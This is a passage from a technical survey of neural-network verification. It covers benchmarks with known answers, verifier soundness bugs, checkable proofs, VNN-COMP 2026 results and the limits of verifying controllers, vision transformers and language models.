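Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, builds networks for which a mathematical argument shows that the property holds, but which a verifier may find difficult. It has nine constructions, including these:

- **Paired ReLUs.** For x between −1 and 1, take the larger of ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). The two inputs always add up to 0.2, so the larger output is at least 0.1. A method that bounds each ReLU separately allows both to be 0.
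- **A constant front end.** The function t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) equals t everywhere between a and b. If the allowed inputs lie in that interval, any network placed after it receives a constant, however large the network is.
- **Shared inputs.** ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative if b is greater than c. Separate bounds on the two terms lose this fact.
- **Exact radius.** Mixed-integer programming finds the distance r to the nearest input with a different label. Any ε below r gives a robust case, and an ε of 0.999·r gives a very tight one.

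Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust cases, with a limit of 600 seconds each:

| Verifier | Proven | False violations | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false violations mainly to numerical tolerance, particularly when ε was 0.999·r. The obvious first check on a claimed violation is to rerun the network on the returned input.

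These 225 cases can't reveal a false proof, because "holds" is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof by raising ε above r, which makes the property false. It came from a bug in how one verifier handled properties that can fail in several ways. Before its main search, the verifier checked each possible failure with mixed-integer programming but returned only the last result. If a 4 could be misclassified as a 9 but not as a 0, and the verifier checked 0 last, it would report that the property held.

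The tool should report a violation if any alternative is possible, and report that the property holds only after ruling out all of them. If it has found no alternative to be possible but at least one is unresolved, it should report "unknown". The developers have since fixed the bug. The paper omits the tool's name because of anonymous review.

Some of the labels are less certain than the term "provably robust" suggests. For the 22 polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched the input box for a decision boundary from 50 random starting points and kept the case if they found none. Failing to falsify a case doesn't prove that it is robust, although α,β-CROWN did certify 16 of the 22. The 31 exact-radius cases depend on a mixed-integer solver, which normally has numerical tolerances. The remaining 172 have written proofs, but these assume exact arithmetic.

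The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2025 competition covers both kinds of error. It translates 100 random logic formulas, half with a solution and half without, into networks, so the right answer is known for every case. Kaulen and colleagues say they will consider using such known answers for scoring in future competitions.

### Proofs that another program can check

Benchmarks test a verifier on selected problems, but a user needs to trust its answer on a new one. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the small network with c = 2.5, the proof could be the tree of sign splits with its three final cases. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the linear bound in each is at least 0. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits.

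Marabou can produce tree-shaped proofs. Their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Large proofs use a lot of memory, and the verifier has to turn off any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes shorter proofs based on a smaller, merged network. One part of each proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network's outputs always include those of the original.

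The method uses CORA to remove neurons with similar ranges and replace their effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, two neurons have a range of exactly 0 and outgoing weights of 1, and a third has a range of 0.09 to 0.11 and an outgoing weight of −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the smaller network adds that interval to the next neuron's constant. The checker recomputes the interval from the weights and ranges.

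Marabou then proves the property for the smaller network, treating each interval as an extra input with lower and upper bounds. To save work, the procedure refines the smaller network without producing proofs, and generates a proof only when the property holds for that network.

The proposal is work in progress, with no measurements of proof size or checking time. The saving may be small if the proof needs most of the network's neurons. A checker could use exact arithmetic, which would remove rounding errors from the proof but not from the deployed network. The checker also can't detect a mistake in the specification, or a difference between the network in the file and the deployed one.

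### Checking a verifier's rules once for all networks

Another way to prevent false proofs is to check the bounding rules before anyone uses them. Developers usually prove by hand that a new rule is sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automates this proof.

The developer describes the method in a small language called ConstraintFlow, specifying the bounds stored for each neuron, the rule for each type of layer and the order in which to apply the rules. The description of DeepPoly takes 20 lines. ProveSound then uses a solver to check whether any combination of values satisfies the bounds before a layer but violates the new bounds after it.

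Suppose a developer writes DeepPoly's upper line for an unstable ReLU as u·z/(u − l) instead of u·(z − l)/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, the faulty line gives 1 at z = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2. The solver can return these values as a counterexample to the rule. It finds none for the correct line, so the corrected rule is sound for every range.

Proving a rule sound is difficult mainly because the rule must work for every possible network, including ones with unusual connections. A model with every possible connection between 10,000 neurons would have about 100 million connections, too many for the solver. ProveSound instead uses a symbolic network, which represents every part of any network to which the rule could apply. Singh and colleagues report that this method can prove rules sound for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

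A developer needs to check a rule only once, whereas a proof-producing verifier must write a new proof for every property. But someone must first translate the method into ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound checks that description rather than the code users run, so a library such as auto_LiRPA could still contain a programming error in a rule that ProveSound has proven sound. ProveSound also wouldn't have caught the bug that Troxell and colleagues found, because the error was in how the tool combined its results. A checkable proof could have exposed that bug, because it would have lacked a valid argument for the alternative that was possible.

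## What present tools can settle

The latest broad test of verification tools is the seventh VNN-COMP, whose organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 properties in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), each by a proof or a counterexample. The average time limit per property ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

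### Scores and counts

Every benchmark has the same weight in the final score. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets 100, and the others get proportional scores. On ACAS Xu, for example, three tools earned the maximum of 1,860 points, and NeuralSAT's 1,830 points gave it a score of 98.4. A tool that came first on all 24 benchmarks would score 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proven | Total |
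|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 1,991 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

The totals are weighted heavily toward one easy benchmark, safeNLP. Nearly a third of the properties concern its small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. On the other 23 benchmarks, it settled 91 percent.

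Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, on 16 regular benchmarks. The problem sets differed between the two years, so a higher total in 2026 wouldn't show that a tool had improved.

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the new tool that came second, in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant that writes code from instructions. The organisers found no incorrect answers from it. It mostly uses known techniques, such as zonotopes, star sets and optimised slopes. One of its developers also leads the work on nnenum, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

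SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, found 85 percent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly add proofs. The exception is SoundnessBench, whose networks were trained so that PGD would miss their counterexamples. SuperSimple found no violations there, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Network size and difficulty

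These benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 |
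| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's properties. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons have narrow ranges.

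α,β-CROWN left 209 properties open, and 190 of them belong to five benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers. On the traffic-sign networks, which round their internal values to −1 or 1, no tool proved any property, and all 36 settled cases are violations.

The share of settled properties on a benchmark isn't the share of ordinary images a tool can handle. The builders of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, removed every image that a basic CROWN pass could prove. A better estimate comes from a larger test that one of the organisers ran to select problems for another benchmark. He trained six classifiers with methods that make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the three narrower networks:

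| Images and largest change per pixel | Correct on unchanged images | Proven robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A wider CIFAR-10 network classified 85.4 percent of images correctly, but at a perturbation radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.3 percent and timed out on 14.3 percent. The wider network's robust share could therefore be as high as 74.6 percent, compared with at most 72.6 percent for the narrower network. The wider network may be more robust, but the tool can't establish this within the time limit.

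### ACAS Xu nine years on

In 2017, checking an ACAS Xu property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47.

Most of the violations concern property 2, on how the networks rate "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found 35 of them but left out the nine networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict. If the run times that Ladner and colleagues list follow the benchmark's usual order, five of those nine networks also violate the property and four satisfy it, which brings the total to about 40 violating networks out of 45.

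α,β-CROWN took between 0.31 and 0.47 seconds on each of the five violations, not counting start-up. Its four proofs took between 2.2 and 2.5 seconds each. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, found three of the five violations in under half a second and missed the other two.

As in 2017, these violations don't show that an aircraft would collide. Faster tools can't change that, because the problem is with the requirement being checked. The 2026 competition also included 50 new monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. Such properties generally require an output to move in one direction as an input rises. All 50 were false. The organisers haven't yet published a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear whether any of those violations would matter in flight.

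### Controllers in a feedback loop

A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers a single advisory. In flight, the aircraft follows the advisory, its position changes, and the network receives a new input. The annual ARCH competition for continuous and hybrid systems has a category for such feedback loops. Its *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers systems in which a feed-forward network is the feedback controller of a physical process.

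To analyse such a loop, a tool encloses the possible states, bounds the controller's outputs on them, and encloses the next states using a model of the motion. It then repeats these steps from the new enclosure. Any unreachable states in that enclosure carry into the next round, so the error can grow with each step.

Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the next state is x + u, and the controller is

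u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)

Here u equals −x/2, so the next state x + u is x/2 and the true range halves at every step. A box bounds x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5 but doesn't record that they have opposite signs, so it allows x + u to reach 1.5. A zonotope keeps most of the connection between x and u and loses accuracy only at the two ReLUs.

| Steps | True range | Zonotopes | Boxes |
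|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±1.5 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±0.24 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±0.06 | ±57.7 |

If the state must stay between −1.2 and 1.2, boxes fail to prove it after the first step. Zonotopes prove it for any number of steps, because the range after one step lies inside the starting range, so the same argument applies at every later step.

One way to avoid the accumulation of errors is to look for a set of safe states that the system can't leave in one step. A verifier then only has to check that single step. The cersyve benchmark contains 12 such problems, from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, and half of the proposed safe sets turned out to be wrong.

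The drone benchmark in the table of sizes uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must fall at every step. If it always falls, the drone settles into a stable position. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding violations in the other 12, and no other tool proved any. But the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs cover only that approximation, so an engineer would have to bound its error before applying them to a real drone.

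### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than the networks in the earlier examples because their attention layers multiply computed values together. A product of two uncertain values has no exact linear formula, even when every ReLU is stable.

The competition's two vision transformers are far simpler than those in use. They have two or three layers and use an easier-to-verify version of one of the usual normalisation steps. They classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties with each pixel allowed to change by 1/255.

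Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proven and received the top score on this benchmark. No tool found a counterexample, so the organisers had no reason to penalise it. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence that the proofs are correct, because the benchmark's builders had already removed nearly all the images on which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. In 2023, Marabou also reported every property in a vision-transformer benchmark as proven, and that result turned out to be unsound. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN left unsettled are better treated as open.

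The largest language model in recent work of this kind is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's predicted next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. The method is based on zonotopes, but it widens its estimates by a safety factor instead of proving that they contain every possible output.

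A factor of 1.5 wasn't always enough, but with a factor of 2, random sampling and PGD found no errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. At a radius of 0.002, the larger factor reduced the share of cases that passed from 54 to 40 percent.

The 450 tests used 150 inputs at three radii each. Even if sampling and PGD detected every error, finding none in 150 independent inputs would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2 percent. The method therefore gives useful evidence about stability near a prompt, but it isn't sound in the sense that α,β-CROWN's bounds are meant to be.

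Models in use are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2 and more than 2 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The property is also narrow, because replacing a word usually moves its representation much further than 0.002. Stability at that radius therefore doesn't show how the model responds to a rephrased question.

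The safeNLP benchmark deals with rephrasing directly, but it verifies only two small classifiers, each attached to a language model. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. The benchmark generates variations of a sentence, and a language model converts each variation into a list of numbers. The classifier must give the correct label everywhere in the smallest box that contains these lists.

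The tools found that 662 of the 1,080 properties are false, although the builders had trained the classifiers to resist attacks within such boxes. A violation may have no practical effect, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A proof may not cover a user's question, because the user's phrasing may fall outside the box. Neither a violation nor a proof covers the language model that produces the classifiers' numerical inputs.

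### Scale and missing specifications

Faster hardware and tighter bounds may raise the size limit, but the number of possible inputs grows much faster than either improves. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^37 prompts of just eight tokens. A verifier can't treat each choice of token as a separate case, and a single box around all their representations would be too large to give useful bounds.

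Most harmful behaviour also has no formula to verify. Whether a model has helped someone build a weapon, for example, depends on the meaning of a long answer, what the user already knows and what they intend to do. A verifier needs a margin it can compute from the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the word "properties" rather than "specifications" for what current tools verify, and the choice is deliberate.

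One workaround is to use a second network to evaluate the output. The competition's cGAN benchmark does this for generated images of a road with a vehicle ahead. The user sets the distance to the vehicle, one network generates the image, and another estimates the distance shown in it. The property requires the two distances to be close. Because only five inputs can vary, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems.

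A proof of this kind shows only that the second network's estimate is close to the requested distance. If that network misjudges an image, the proof relies on the mistaken estimate. The same problem would arise if a second model rated a language model's answers for harm. The verifier could at best prove that the rating never exceeds a threshold, so a harmful answer mistakenly rated below the threshold would still satisfy the property.

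### How useful the methods are in practice

The best argument for these methods comes from small networks with written requirements. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The company expects certification authorities to require rigorous verification of such components. Seven tools settled all 62 of the networks' properties, proving 45 and finding violations of 17. Tests alone couldn't have proved the 45 properties, and each violation gives engineers a specific input to examine.

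Critics can point out that researchers choose the competition's problems to suit their tools. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and some teams tune their settings for each benchmark. The robustness properties cover only tiny changes to individual images, and even for these, the networks that are easiest to verify are less accurate. The organisers' aims for future competitions include less tuning and stricter soundness checks.

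The network a tool verifies also differs from the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques can't certify that the software is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems written in C, which include the rounding that occurs at run time. The largest network among them has 170,000 parameters, so checks at this level start with much smaller networks than VGG-16.

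These objections limit what a proof covers, but the proof can still be useful. For a controller with five inputs, a two-second proof is worth having even if engineers must check the software separately. For a large language model, the tools can't yet prove even the narrow properties that researchers know how to specify.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the number of inputs, the access to the network and whether someone can write the requirement as a formula.

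| Situation | Methods to try | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with few inputs | Sampling and PGD, then linear bounds with input splitting | A proof or a counterexample for every allowed input, often within seconds |
| Controller in a feedback loop | A one-step check of a safe set or Lyapunov function; otherwise zonotopes or star sets over a fixed number of steps | Safety under the chosen model of the motion |
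| Image classifier with known weights | PGD from many starting points, then α,β-CROWN or a similar tool that splits on ReLUs | Robustness to small pixel changes around one image at a time |
| Access only to the output labels | HopSkipJump, or PopSkipJump if the labels are noisy | Counterexamples and an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but no proof |
| Camera-based system with no formula for realistic inputs | DeepJanus or Mimicry, with people checking the images | Examples of failures and of inputs near the boundary |
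| Harmful behaviour with no formal specification | Testing with human or automated judges; proofs only for narrower properties that someone can write down | Evidence about the cases tested, and no guarantee for the rest |
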